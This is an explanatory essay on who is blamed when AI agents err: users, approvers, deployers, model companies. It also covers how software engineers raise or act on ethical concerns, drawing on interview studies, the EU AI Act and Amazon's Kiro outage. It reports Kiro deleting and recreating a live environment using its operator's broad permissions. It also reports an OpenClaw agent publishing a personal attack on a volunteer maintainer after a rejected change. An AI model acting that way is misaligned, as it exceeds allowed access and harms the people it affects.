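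Tying duties to knowledge also rewards companies for knowing less. The usual remedy is to count what a party could have found out with reasonable effort. People will disagree about what is reasonable, but it surely includes a ten-minute test with a long document and excludes investigating every user of a free tool. It is harder to settle how duties should depend on control. The practitioners in Orr and Davis's study controlled the methods but not the goals, so giving them a duty to prevent harm would achieve little unless they could also refuse an instruction. Otherwise a company could make a junior engineer responsible for preventing harm while still making the decisions itself.

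Even a good division of duties mainly catches faults. In Widder and Nafus's interviews, privacy and narrow kinds of bias got attention partly because a team could turn them into a task. Nearly half of the participants mentioned privacy laws or similar rules. A researcher working for the military worried about measurable bias in weapons but less about how his customers chose whom to aim them at. Job loss is even harder to turn into a task for one team, because it happens when every part works. If the insurer's agent decides claims correctly and forty claims handlers lose their jobs, there is no faulty connector to repair, and every supplier can say, largely correctly, that staffing is the insurer's decision. But the consultant who set the agent to decide 80% of claims without staff knew what the setting was for, and so did the product team if it used that figure to sell the agent.

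## Who is blamed when an agent makes a mistake

Builders disagree about whether to blame the person who was using an agent when it made a mistake. One developer whom Lee and colleagues interviewed at IBM called the agent "just a tool for the office worker" and said that if the tool works badly, "the office worker is to blame". Another said that "you don't want to fire an employee" because the agent did something wrong. Eight of the 35 developers interviewed were concerned that accountability was unclear. One developer complained that there was "no one ready to take the responsibility".

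The two developers may disagree less than they seem to, because one was talking about fault and the other about punishment. A clerk who misses an obviously strange payment may deserve some blame without deserving to lose their job. But the company still has to explain the loss to somebody. It can blame the clerk who gave the instruction, whoever approved the payment, its own management, the company that made the language model, or the agent.

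### The user who gave the instruction

There is a good case for holding users responsible, because they choose the task, know the setting, and can often stop the agent. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a legal study with funding from Microsoft, observe that users understand best how they will use an AI system, and therefore what could happen if it fails. They mean mainly firms, but the same is often true of a single clerk. Suppose a clerk knows that one supplier's invoice is in dispute and still tells the invoice agent to pay everything outstanding by five o'clock. No builder could have known about the dispute, so blaming the builder for that payment would be unfair. It would also give clerks less reason to think before instructing the agent.

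The comparison with a tool supports this only when the tool works. A carpenter who hits his thumb with a hammer is at fault, but if the head flies off, the manufacturer may be. The IBM developer blamed the office worker for a tool that was "not working well", which is like blaming the carpenter for the loose head. The same developer also said that the agent's constraints were "not really constraints", so office workers would be taking the blame for behaviour that the developer did not know how to prevent.

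This developer also thought visible sources would help users check the agent's summaries. Somebody who has the source one click away and has time to read it, but doesn't, is at fault in a way that somebody who sees only the finished answer is not. It also matters whether the user can reverse a mistake. Another IBM developer tried to make sure that "whatever the agent does can be undone", but acknowledged that some actions can't be. A clerk can delete a bad email draft, but may not be able to recover a bank transfer even with the bank's help.

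Builders can also use a disclaimer to shift responsibility to users without giving them more control. One IBM developer called a disclaimer "a crappy solution" and said, "It's just giving up." Even this developer had trouble working out which team was responsible when an action failed, and a user who has read a general warning is even less able to do so.

In their 2019 interviews on Finnish healthcare projects, Vakkuri and colleagues spoke to a team building a speech tool that could affect the diagnosis of memory disorders. People could take the tool's test unsupervised. The developers thought it was enough to leave responsibility with the user and to stress that the tool did not make the formal diagnosis. They also assumed that users wouldn't be curious about how it worked.

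In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) describe disclaimers and terms of service as ways for companies to push accountability onto other companies, users or the AI system. They used 15 papers to draw up a list of conditions that defeat accountability, then refined it using interviews with 27 AI professionals, of whom 13 had technical backgrounds, seven legal and seven sociotechnical. The interviews came from a broader project on accountability, and one researcher coded them all. The interviews are useful for learning what arguments people make, but not for estimating how many builders make them.

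Some warnings help people decide what to check, such as a warning to a clerk that the agent often misreads handwritten invoices. If the warning is only that "AI can make mistakes", the clerk doesn't know where to look and has to check all of the agent's work or none of it.

### The person who approved the action

Seven of the IBM developers required a person to approve or revise what the agent did. One agent, for example, asked for confirmation before it ran a function that deleted policies. This is a natural safeguard, but it also changes who looks responsible. If an agent pays a forged invoice after a clerk approves the payment, the mistake looks like the clerk's rather than the agent's.

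Whether the clerk gains any real control depends on the workload. Suppose one clerk has to approve 600 payments in an eight-hour day. Even without breaks, the time for each payment is

$$\frac{8 \times 3600}{600} = 48 \text{ seconds}.$$

If 1% of the payments are wrong, six wrong payments reach the clerk every day. A clerk who catches 70% of them approves the other $6 \times 0.3 = 1.8$ a day, or roughly 400 in a working year, and those payments go out under the clerk's name. To let through only one a week, the clerk would have to catch about 97% of the errors.

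The clerk has very little control over the approval process. A manager decided that one person should approve 600 payments, and the builders decided what the approval screen shows. The clerk could hold back every payment that looks at all doubtful, but the manager and the suppliers would soon complain.

A better agent can even make the clerk look worse. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, only about three wrong payments arrive each week. After hundreds of correct payments in a row, the clerk may stop looking closely and catch only 30% of the errors. About two a week now get through instead of nine, which is much better for the company. But the clerk misses most of the errors, and each missed one will probably look obvious to an investigator who already knows the payment was wrong. Reed and colleagues warn that people who review an AI system's suggestions may rubber-stamp them, and they consider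 the employer responsible for preventing this through training and procedures.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In Elish's comparison, the human operator protects the technology and its makers by absorbing the blame for an accident, despite having had only limited control over what happened. Elish developed the idea from accidents in heavily automated systems, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The clerk fits the description if the company treats the two payments a day as carelessness. If the company expected those losses, budgeted for them and tells the clerk so, the clerk is just doing a check that everyone knows is imperfect.

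Nguyen and colleagues have a similar category, "nominal responsibility", for people who are formally responsible but have no authority to intervene. Only three passages in their interviews were about it, compared with 13 about shifting blame. Most of the people they interviewed were specialists and researchers, who may rarely meet the clerks who press the button.

Fewer approvals would help the clerk. Suppose software picks out the 60 riskiest payments, which include four of the day's six errors. The clerk now has eight minutes for each payment and catches 95% of those errors, so she lets through 0.2 a day, or one a week. The other two errors go out unchecked each day, which brings the total to 2.2, slightly more than before. The company is about as well protected either way, but it is now responsible for most of the errors itself, because it chose which payments nobody would check. An employer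 who wants a named person responsible for every payment may therefore prefer the 600 approvals, even if they prevent hardly any more losses.

Companies that use many agents can't easily have a person approve everything. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten specialists in AI governance and drew on a survey of 370 executives. One specialist insisted on "human validation" before an agent changes the settings on machinery. But the specialists said that deployers struggle to oversee every agent, and that at some companies, staff without technical training had created thousands of them. In the survey, 40% of executives rated human oversight of high-impact decisions as highly critical, and 80.2% rated automatic blocks on agents that break policy as critical or highly critical. These figures use different cut-offs, so they don't show that executives prefer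 the blocks. Elsayed and Jones both work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software and so stands to gain from concerns about oversight.

### Amazon's "user error"

In mid-December 2025, a system at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), went down for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that this happened because engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on (Rosner-Uddin, 2026, *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*). The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* adds that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off, but in this case had its operator's permissions (Hart, 2026).

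In a published rebuttal, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically access controls that someone had set up wrongly, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also said the event was very small, with only one service down, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers got in touch about it. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon called the involvement of AI a "coincidence" and said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the employee had "broader permissions than expected".

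Amazon has a point about the permissions. An agent without the right to delete an environment can't delete it, and a careless engineer with the same rights could have done the same damage. But although any tool could have caused the outage, some may have been more likely to than others. An engineer with excessive permissions may work for years without thinking of deleting a live system to fix a fault in it, while an agent may treat this as a reasonable step and can act before anyone notices. If so, excessive permissions are more dangerous with an agent than with a person, and the people who build agents are in the best position to know this.

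The problem extends beyond Amazon. The specialists whom Elsayed and Jones interviewed worried that agents usually run with the access rights of whoever created them. "User error" can therefore cover decisions by several people. One person let Kiro make the changes without closer supervision, another set the permissions too broadly, and a builder designed Kiro so that it could act with its operator's permissions.

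Employees had also come under pressure to use the agent. Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use and was tracking adoption closely. This weakens the argument that users chose the tool, although it doesn't excuse an engineer who left the agent unsupervised on a live system. A senior AWS employee quoted in the Financial Times called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", which suggests that managers could have foreseen them too. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon later changed its guidelines for software engineers to put results for customers ahead of how much AI they use.

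Both sides had reasons to tell the story as they did. Amazon sells Kiro, so an error by its own staff is less embarrassing than an error by its product. Some employees who talked to the Financial Times already had doubts about the push to use AI tools. An AWS spokesperson quoted by GeekWire also disputed one detail of the newspaper's report, saying that a second outage took place elsewhere in Amazon, not at AWS.

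After the December event, Amazon made review by a colleague mandatory for access to live systems. This is sensible because it guards against mistakes by any engineer, not only those involved in December. Those engineers only partly fit the idea of a moral crumple zone. They had more control than the clerk with 600 payments, since they could have watched what Kiro was doing, but they may not have known how much it could do.

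Amazon gave a similar explanation a few months later. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four serious incidents on Amazon's retail website in one week. In a second rebuttal, Amazon said that only one incident involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool took from an outdated internal wiki. It again called this a user error, but added that "our systems allowed" the error to have a broader impact than it should have. Fortune (2026) reports that CNBC and the Financial Times saw internal documents that originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". Someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss the incidents. Outsiders can't tell whether they were correcting a mistake or protecting the product.

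*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), published on Kiro's own blog, describes an Amazon team's arrangement that gives the approver a more meaningful decision. The team uses an agent to investigate alarms. Almost all of its actions (96.9%) only read data, and the team can put controls on the rest. When an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the agent produced a diagnosis and a recommendation in less than 14 minutes, and the engineer on call typed one sentence to say what should happen next. This is a much better use of a person than 600 approvals. But the decision would still have been the engineer's if the agent's brief had been wrong, and a tired person is unlikely to reinvestigate the competing explanations that the agent had ruled out.

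### The agent itself

An agent is a poor target for blame because nobody can punish it in a way that matters to it. An engineering manager told Nguyen and colleagues, "We cannot put an algorithm to jail." Another of their interviewees, a strategy adviser, thought punishing a machine that nobody can rehabilitate was probably inadequate. Accountability in Bovens's sense requires a sanction, whether or not software makes decisions.

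Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument because an organisation that chooses to use such a system and acts on its results is responsible for them.

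It is harder to blame a person for what an agent does when nobody knows who is running it. Nguyen and colleagues discuss an agent built with OpenClaw, a free framework, that proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts. After the change was rejected, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on one of the library's volunteer maintainers. Its profiles on several websites passed for a person's, and nobody could identify its operator for more than a week. The volunteer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent.

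Nguyen and colleagues conclude that some arrangements of people, software and institutions make accountability impossible. They found 17 of their 20 conditions in the OpenClaw case, but this is weak evidence because they picked the case as an illustration and used only three public sources. They accept that changing the arrangement can make accountability possible, and in this case a fairly modest change might have been enough. If the websites had required a named owner for every automated account, the volunteer would have had someone to complain to.

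Even knowing who owns an agent doesn't settle who is to blame for its mistakes. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) distinguish an agent's owner from the company that supplies its model and from other people who give it instructions, and they leave open which of these parties should be held responsible for the harm it does.

### The deployer and the model company

A computer science professor interviewed by Nguyen and colleagues compared AI to a dog, saying that if it bites you, you sue the owner and not the dog. The most natural equivalent of the owner is the organisation that deploys the agent, because it decided to use the agent, gets the savings, and can switch it off. Elsayed and Jones report that regulators also hold the deployer responsible, not the company that supplied the model.

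Deployers can reply that they don't know enough about what they bought. Reed and colleagues point out that suppliers often keep information about risks to themselves for commercial reasons, and may not know about a risk they created.

The model company can't check the payment limit at every company that uses an invoice agent. One researcher whom Nguyen and colleagues interviewed asked whether a developer is still accountable for a model that has been learning from new data in the six months since its release. Many agents don't learn this way, but their deployers keep giving them new tools and permissions, so the question is still fair.

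Between them is the product team, which may also want to shift the blame. A machine-learning engineer imagined Boeing blaming a supplier for a failure and thought that AI developers could similarly argue, "I am just using someone else's component." But Boeing chooses and tests its parts, and an injured passenger doesn't have to find out who made the faulty one. The company that assembled the agent should likewise answer to its customers first, and then take the matter up with the model company.

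An employer needs good records to work out who was responsible for a mistake. One IBM developer said that clients in regulated industries wanted to see "each and every step" their agent took. With such a log, the employer could see whether a clerk gave a bad instruction, the agent misread a good one, or a connected tool returned the wrong data. But Reed and colleagues point out that detailed records can also be evidence against the firm that keeps them.

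### How European law divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act divides duties between the "provider", the company that develops an AI system, and the "deployer", the organisation that uses it at work. (Reed and colleagues call the deployer the "user".) One firm can be both. A deployer also takes on a provider's duties if it sells a system under its own name, substantially modifies it, or starts using it for a high-risk purpose, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*.

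The most detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment. Before anyone uses such a system, its provider must follow procedures meant to ensure it is safe. The provider must also design it so that people can oversee it effectively, taking into account their tendency to trust it too much. The deployer has five main duties under Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent and trained people to oversee the system, check the quality of the data it puts in, monitor the system and keep logs, and suspend use if it has reason to think there is a risk. Reed and colleagues consider the duty to suspend absolute, while most of the others require only reasonable care. A deployer must have a monitoring system, for instance, but doesn't have to guarantee that it will prevent harm.

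Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that came into force that July postponed them. For stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, the new date is December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. But the EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which include the language models inside agents, since August 2026. Under these rules, model companies have to document how they trained and tested a model and give information to the businesses that build on it. This information has to be general, because a model company can describe known biases in its training data but can't predict how they will affect a particular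 bank.

Some of what builders say fits this division. Those who point to the deployer are right that it has its own duties, and the limited duties of model companies support those who say they can't foresee every use. The claim that "the office worker is to blame" fits badly, because an employee is neither a provider nor a deployer under the Act, and the employer has to choose and train the person who oversees a high-risk system. If that person has 48 seconds for each decision, the employer has probably failed in its duty. A provider of a high-risk system also can't use a disclaimer as a substitute for designing the system so that people can oversee it.

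Builders may not have the Act in mind when they assign blame. In interviews by Nguyen and colleagues, 38 passages concerned unclear or conflicting rules, more than any other theme. Another 20 concerned people who had no contact with the relevant standards or didn't know about them. These are counts of passages, not people, but they suggest that many builders decide who is responsible based on their own sense of the job.

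The Act will also leave many cases unresolved, even after 2027. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, but one that pays invoices or writes code generally isn't, and the Act imposes few duties on systems outside its categories. If the invoice agent pays a forged invoice, the vendor's contract will probably determine who bears the loss, and the employer will decide what happens to the clerk.

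British financial regulation instead makes certain senior managers personally responsible for meeting the regulator's requirements. Reed and colleagues note that regulators in practice often settle for diligent precautions rather than punishing every failure. Even so, the rule puts pressure on someone with the authority to change the workload. Unlike the clerk who approves the payments, a senior manager who learns that two wrong ones are getting through each day can hire a second clerk or slow the agent down.

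## What happens when a team member raises a concern

The junior tester who knows that the invoice agent can't spot forgeries could mention it to a colleague, tell a manager, ask for an ethics review, refuse to approve the release, or say nothing. Only someone with the power to delay the release can make sure the team fixes the flaw first.

Many developers have faced a choice like this. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners. Of the 181 who answered the relevant question, 68 said their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical. *A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) reports that more than half of 421 developers surveyed in the San Francisco Bay Area had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company.

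Miklian and Hoelscher also asked developers what they would do if they felt pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by creating a security feature that could help surveil citizens. Of the 421 developers, 74% said they would still build it, and 26% said they would refuse or raise it with someone more senior. The example is vague, so some of the 74% may have pictured a feature they thought was legitimate. But fewer than 26% might refuse or raise the matter if given a real task.

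### Why people keep a concern to themselves

Team members keep some concerns to themselves. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied people's "license to critique" in discussions of AI ethics, meaning their freedom to raise concerns beyond those in their company's guidelines. They recruited 16 people in four existing teams: two at a US technology company, one at a European streaming company, and a group of activists. Each team spent 90 minutes playing a card game about what could go wrong with products such as autonomous food delivery. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players separately and asked how the game compared with their usual discussions.

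Team members judged whether a concern was in "scope", which usually meant the team could deal with it by changing the product. One participant said that objections to the climate impact of language models fell on "deaf ears", because the team had instructions to use them. Objecting was also hard in a large meeting while colleagues filled the chat with praise for a new technology. People told one woman she was "too negative", and after that she tried to save her disagreement for the things she felt most strongly about.

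A researcher on the same woman's team talked about privacy and fairness with everyone, but she talked about AI displacing workers with only some colleagues because she assumed the others weren't interested. During the game she heard the others speak more freely and realised how easy it was to misjudge them. Another reason job loss rarely comes up when builders discuss risks may be that team members who worry about it talk only to people who already agree.

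Students may misjudge their peers in a similar way. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Among those in or just past their final year, 26% had no concern about working for a company that harms people's mental health, but 43% thought the field as a whole had none. If the tester makes the same mistake about the rest of the team, several people could know about the same flaw and each assume nobody else minds.

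Managers affect what people will say. One player felt free to talk about "weird or risky" things because the boss wasn't there, and another wouldn't have brought up worker exploitation in front of managers. But a team that played with its manager said it hadn't held back. That team's job was to advise on the ethics of the company's products, so its members were used to such conversations.

A game is unlikely to solve the problem, because people who discuss imaginary failures openly can become defensive when the conversation turns to their own project. But it may help them find allies. All four teams had discussed AI ethics before and agreed to let researchers watch them, so people on other teams probably have less freedom to object.

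### What happened to engineers who spoke up

The most detailed account of what happens after someone raises a concern is *It's about power* (2023), by Widder, Zhen and colleagues. In 2022 they surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 of them about ethical concerns with systems they had been asked to work on. They deliberately didn't define "ethical". They recruited through Twitter, programming forums and the Stack Overflow blog, so the sample consists of people who had a concern and wanted to talk about it. Readers can therefore learn from the study how such disputes go, but can't use it to estimate how common they are.

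Seventeen respondents described concerns about military uses, 14 about privacy, 13 about advertising and 11 about surveillance of workers or citizens. Only three wrote about labour displacement, and one of them thought the software "could very well put some people out of a job". Unlike the IBM developers, these engineers could name any concern, so the design of a questionnaire can't explain why so few mentioned jobs. But in 2022 software could replace much less office work than it can now.

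What happened next depended heavily on what the engineer was objecting to.

| Object of the concern | Example | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | An error in a safety simulation for construction cranes | The company investigated and found a data entry mistake |
| A feature | Rounded map coordinates that could deny people flood insurance | The client refused to change it, and the engineer quit |
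| A whole product | A model to find customers likely to take on unsustainable debt | The engineer left and doubted that the others could finish it |
| The business itself | Payday lending | The engineer saw no point in raising it |

Even a small technical fix can fail if the person paying for the software doesn't want the change. The engineer who found the crane error wanted the same thing as the company, which was nervous after several widely reported accidents. The insurance engineer, who had lost belongings in a flood himself, also made a modest request. He wanted the software to answer "maybe" for properties close to a boundary so that somebody would check. The client told him she didn't care, and his manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him.

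A manager may agree with a concern and still not act on it. One engineer's manager wanted an app to show where employees were at all times, although most of them would install it on their own phones. The engineer suggested turning the tracking off whenever someone left the work site. The manager accepted the point about privacy but wouldn't approve the extra work. In the invoice case, the tester could persuade the product manager that forgeries are a serious risk, and the product manager could still put the release date first.

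Raising a concern can also be hard on the person who does it. One engineer spent weeks in bed with depression after failing to get a concern resolved. The insurance engineer, who left more than one job over ethics, was once so distressed that he threw up in the car park before work. He became cynical and tried not to get too involved in new jobs so they would be easier to leave.

### Presenting a concern as a business problem

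Many employees avoid the word "ethics". A machine-learning researcher worried that a project to identify people from their faces would lead to bias and surveillance. He told his managers that the team was too small for it and suggested a simpler product that only checks whether two pictures show the same person. They agreed. The invoice tester could say, without mentioning moral responsibility, that customers will cancel their contracts if the agent pays forged invoices.

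Richmond Wong studied user experience professionals, who design how people interact with software. They tried to change their companies' values and practices while staying within what they thought the company would accept. In 2021 Wong called this "soft resistance". In other research, some employees present an ethical concern as a financial or reputational risk, or turn a value into something the company already measures. For example, someone who cares about accessibility might talk about how many customers give up because they can't read the screen.

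This gives a manager a reason to act that fits the manager's own targets, and nobody has to admit they planned something wrong. It also protects the person who raises the concern. In a 2020 study of fairness checklists, Michael Madaio and colleagues found that some workers feared for their careers if they openly argued for fairness, or thought colleagues would see them as troublemakers.

The disadvantage of recasting a concern as a business problem is that the argument holds only as long as the business reason does. The researcher who said his team was too small would need a new argument if the company hired ten more people. Some harms also have no business cost. A clerk's lost salary is a saving for the customer, so treating it as a business metric would make the agent look better.

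A team that accepts the company's metrics may also have to accept a standard of proof that nobody can meet. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes an intern at a company that made money by keeping users engaged. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. He never saw anyone find evidence that strong, and without it the company continued to put engagement first.

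### Why ethics reviews stall

Many companies have formal channels for concerns. In an ethics review, specialists or a committee examine a product. A checklist is a set of questions that the product team answers itself, and an impact assessment is a written account of whom a product could affect and how. Some companies also employ responsible AI staff to find and reduce harms. These channels could spare the tester from confronting a manager alone, but only if someone uses them early enough and has the authority to act on the result.

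In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26people at 19 organisations who worked on responsible AI. Eleven volunteered for this work on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Most organisations acted only under outside pressure, especially from the press or regulators. Some staff used this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers found possible bias in models about to go into use.

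Rakova and colleagues did their interviews in late 2019. Three years later, dedicated ethics jobs evidently hadn't solved the problem. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom had experience of ethics work, mostly at large technology companies. The ethics workers' colleagues were usually friendly and wanted to help. But product managers controlled the time and money, and teams often asked for a review only after they had trained a model and set a launch date. By then, the most useful advice might be to postpone the launch or not to use AI at all. One former ethics worker said that no vice-president would support the ethics team in "getting in the way of somebody's product launch".

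Reviewers also struggled to set measurable targets for ethics. When one participant recommended tools for checking whether a model treated groups fairly, engineers asked whether they needed to reach 80% or 85%, but often no such number existed. The question was reasonable because engineers need to know when they have done enough, but a team that finds a number may stop asking whether it should build the product. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*, argues that model cards and similar tools can give quantified evidence so much authority that people's lived experience counts for less.

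Reorganisations made matters worse. The intern at the engagement company had three bosses in three months. Ethics staff often have no power to order a change, so they rely on knowing which manager will listen and which engineer the others respect. A reorganisation can make months of that learning useless.

A checklist can help someone who is nervous about speaking up, because answering an official question is less risky than raising a problem uninvited. Madaio and colleagues thought checklists could strengthen individual advocates in this way. But concerns that aren't on the list may come to seem out of place. A participant in the card game study said that her company's internal tools covered issues such as the use of protected demographic information more than effects on society beyond the company's platform. If the checklist for an invoice agent covers fraud but not jobs, it helps the tester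 who found the forgery problem but does little for a colleague worried about the clerks.

A reviewer without authority may end up worse off than the person who raised the concern. One participant in Ali and colleagues' study, who had started the ethics work at his company, left because he expected to find a problem close to a launch and have to become a whistleblower, with "really no protections in place".

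Ethics staff have their own reasons to think reviews should have more power, and a product manager would probably describe the same meetings differently. Ali and colleagues did speak to a director who had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said small teams couldn't keep auditing every product and that each product team had its own standards. He also said his company was well managed and ethical problems rarely surfaced there, but academics had repeatedly criticised its algorithms for racial bias.

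More recent surveys of practitioners, which Olson and colleagues ran in August 2024 and January 2025, partly confirm the interviews. Of the 22 people who said deadlines came first when a company developed new features and who answered a follow-up question, 14 said that this interfered with ethics. But the responses about speaking up were less bleak. Among the 123 people who saw ethical issues in their employer's software, 61% felt that the employer valued their opinions on those issues, and about a quarter said they could rarely or never intervene. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, suggests that developers have some authority to intervene for ethical reasons but often don't realise how many ethical decisions they make. People in ordinary development jobs may have more success with small problems than ethics staff have with large ones.

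### Refusing the work

Some of the engineers whom Widder, Zhen and colleagues studied refused without telling anyone. One who had to build a way around spam filters deliberately built it badly, and another only pretended to finish a task. This is relatively safe for the engineer, but managers can't respond to an objection they don't know about. An engineer who secretly does a poor job on an agent that handles payments could also harm customers and suppliers.

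Asking for a different project is more honest. In IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), Rob Howard, who runs an AI education company, says many organisations will agree to this. One company in the 2022 survey had a policy that nobody had to work on software for military use. Reassignment spares the objector from doing work they think is wrong, but the project usually continues. It also requires the company to have other work available. One engineer thought seniority had made it easier to ask.

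An ultimatum puts more pressure on the company. An engineer who thought a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients told his manager, "you are going to have to write me up or fire me". The managers then reconsidered whether they needed the update. Other engineers had less leverage, and one suggested that a threat works better when many people make it together. A company that can easily do without one objector may not be able to do without half a team.

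Resignation had mixed results too. The engineer who objected to location tracking heard after he left that the client had cancelled the project. The engineer on the debt project believed that nobody else there had the skills to deploy the model. But when another engineer turned down a contract, the company hired someone else, which made him wish he had taken the job and done it badly. The argument that somebody else would build the system is therefore only sometimes true, and the engineer may not find out whether it is until after leaving.

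### Who can afford to object

Engineers are freer to refuse when they could easily manage without the job. In the 2022 interviews, one engineer argued that software engineers had a special duty to be stubborn about ethics because those he knew found new work within a week or two, even after the 2008 financial crash. Andrew Duca, who runs a tax software company, told IT Brew that by 2026 developers had become more afraid of not finding another job. He also thought that high pay makes people ignore a lot, so a well-paid engineer with plenty of savings won't necessarily object more.

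Respondents to the 2022 survey named family, debts and "money" as obstacles. One interviewee could more easily do without his salary because he had received life insurance money after his father died, and another's parents had promised to help. Losing a job is much worse for people whose immigration status depends on it. Holders of the US H-1B visa, for example, have only a short time to find another job before they have to leave the country. Two engineers with the same title and salary on the same team can therefore face very different risks if they refuse the same task.

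Someone who raises a concern can get a bad reference that hurts their chances of finding another job. A director in the aid sector told one objector that his contract protected him from being fired, but that the sector was small and his career there was more or less over. Consultants faced added pressure because their firms wanted future work from the client. Some people found it harder to challenge a boss they liked, and one said that working remotely had helped because he cared less about his manager's opinion.

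Rank affects whether people listen. A data scientist who volunteered for responsible AI work told Rakova and colleagues that more senior people made the decisions and weren't open to scrutiny. In the card game study, a woman without an engineering background said that when an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed wrong, she wondered whether she was mistaken herself. Junior people may see a flaw first because they do the testing, but their position makes it hard to insist that others take it seriously.

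The evidence on race and gender is mixed. Ali and colleagues' participants thought people from marginalised groups took the greatest risks when they raised concerns, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google was widely reported. In Olson and colleagues' survey, however, women, Black respondents and people from the Global South were more likely than men, white respondents and people from the Global North to say they shared their views on ethical issues with senior colleagues and that their employer valued those views. Black respondents and people from the Global South also reported more influence on the final product.

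That survey can't separate the effects of race or gender from those of country. The two largest groups were white men from the Global North (62 people) and Black women from the Global South (61), and a third of the sample came from South Africa. Olson and colleagues suggest that Ubuntu, a philosophy of communal responsibility, and South African company governance may explain the difference. Respondents' workplaces may also have differed, since women and Black respondents were more likely to say that their employers had discussed ethics when they joined. The results don't show that a Black woman at a large American technology company can object more safely than her white male colleagues. The same people could speak up more often and also face worse consequences for it.

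People who expect to have little power inside a company can choose not to join it, and some engineers found it easier to turn down a job than to leave one. But most of the students in Abdalla and colleagues' survey had applied to at least one of the five largest technology companies. On average, they ranked pay first and ethical concerns last among six listed considerations in choosing a job. The ranking shows only relative importance, so they might still refuse some well-paid jobs on ethical grounds.

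The researchers also checked whether students had applied to companies connected with practices that concerned them. They gave specific examples to those who had, and only 55% then said they were less likely to apply. The rest often said that somebody else would take the job, that they needed the experience, or that it depended on the team. One student said they would take an internship "from Satan" to avoid homelessness. The team can matter, since a student who opposes military work might reasonably apply to Amazon to improve its shopping site. But a new graduate may have little say over which team they join, or what that team works on a year later.

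### What protects someone who objects

Whistleblower laws generally protect people who go to particular recipients, such as a regulator, to report illegal conduct or certain serious dangers, but they don't give employees a general right to object to a product. Most of the concerns in the 2022 survey were about practices that engineers thought were wrong, whether or not they were illegal. If an agent works as advertised and a customer lawfully dismisses forty clerks, an engineer who objects has nothing to report under these laws.

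California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025. As signed, it protects employees at developers of the most powerful models who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employers may not retaliate against them for reporting a breach of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". The Act defines such a risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The law could help a safety researcher at a leading AI company, but not the tester at a firm that sells invoice agents.

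Contracts can also keep people quiet. A non-disclosure agreement forbids revealing confidential information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if everything in it is already public. In the United States, neither can generally stop a person from reporting a crime to the authorities, but this protection is little help to someone who wants to warn the public about a lawful product. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened departing employees in its exit documents with the loss of shares they had already earned if they didn't sign a non-disparagement agreement. The company dropped the practice after press reports. Confidentiality also limits what researchers can learn. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined to take part because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

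Legal protection usually takes effect after an employer has retaliated, when the employee may already have lost the job. One engineer in the 2022 interviews planned to collect documents for the FBI about a project he thought would break the rules, but he didn't go through with it. A manager who can move them to another project helps most objectors more than legal protection does.

### Whether any employee should be able to stop a release

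Some people who work on responsible AI want employees to have much more power. At a workshop where Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings, several groups proposed that people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, should be able to veto an AI system. Such a veto, which nobody could overrule, would have helped the tester.

Managers have a good argument against an individual veto. Suppose 50 people work on a product, and each has an independent 2% chance of objecting to a release that is actually acceptable. The chance that at least one of them blocks it is

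$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%.$$

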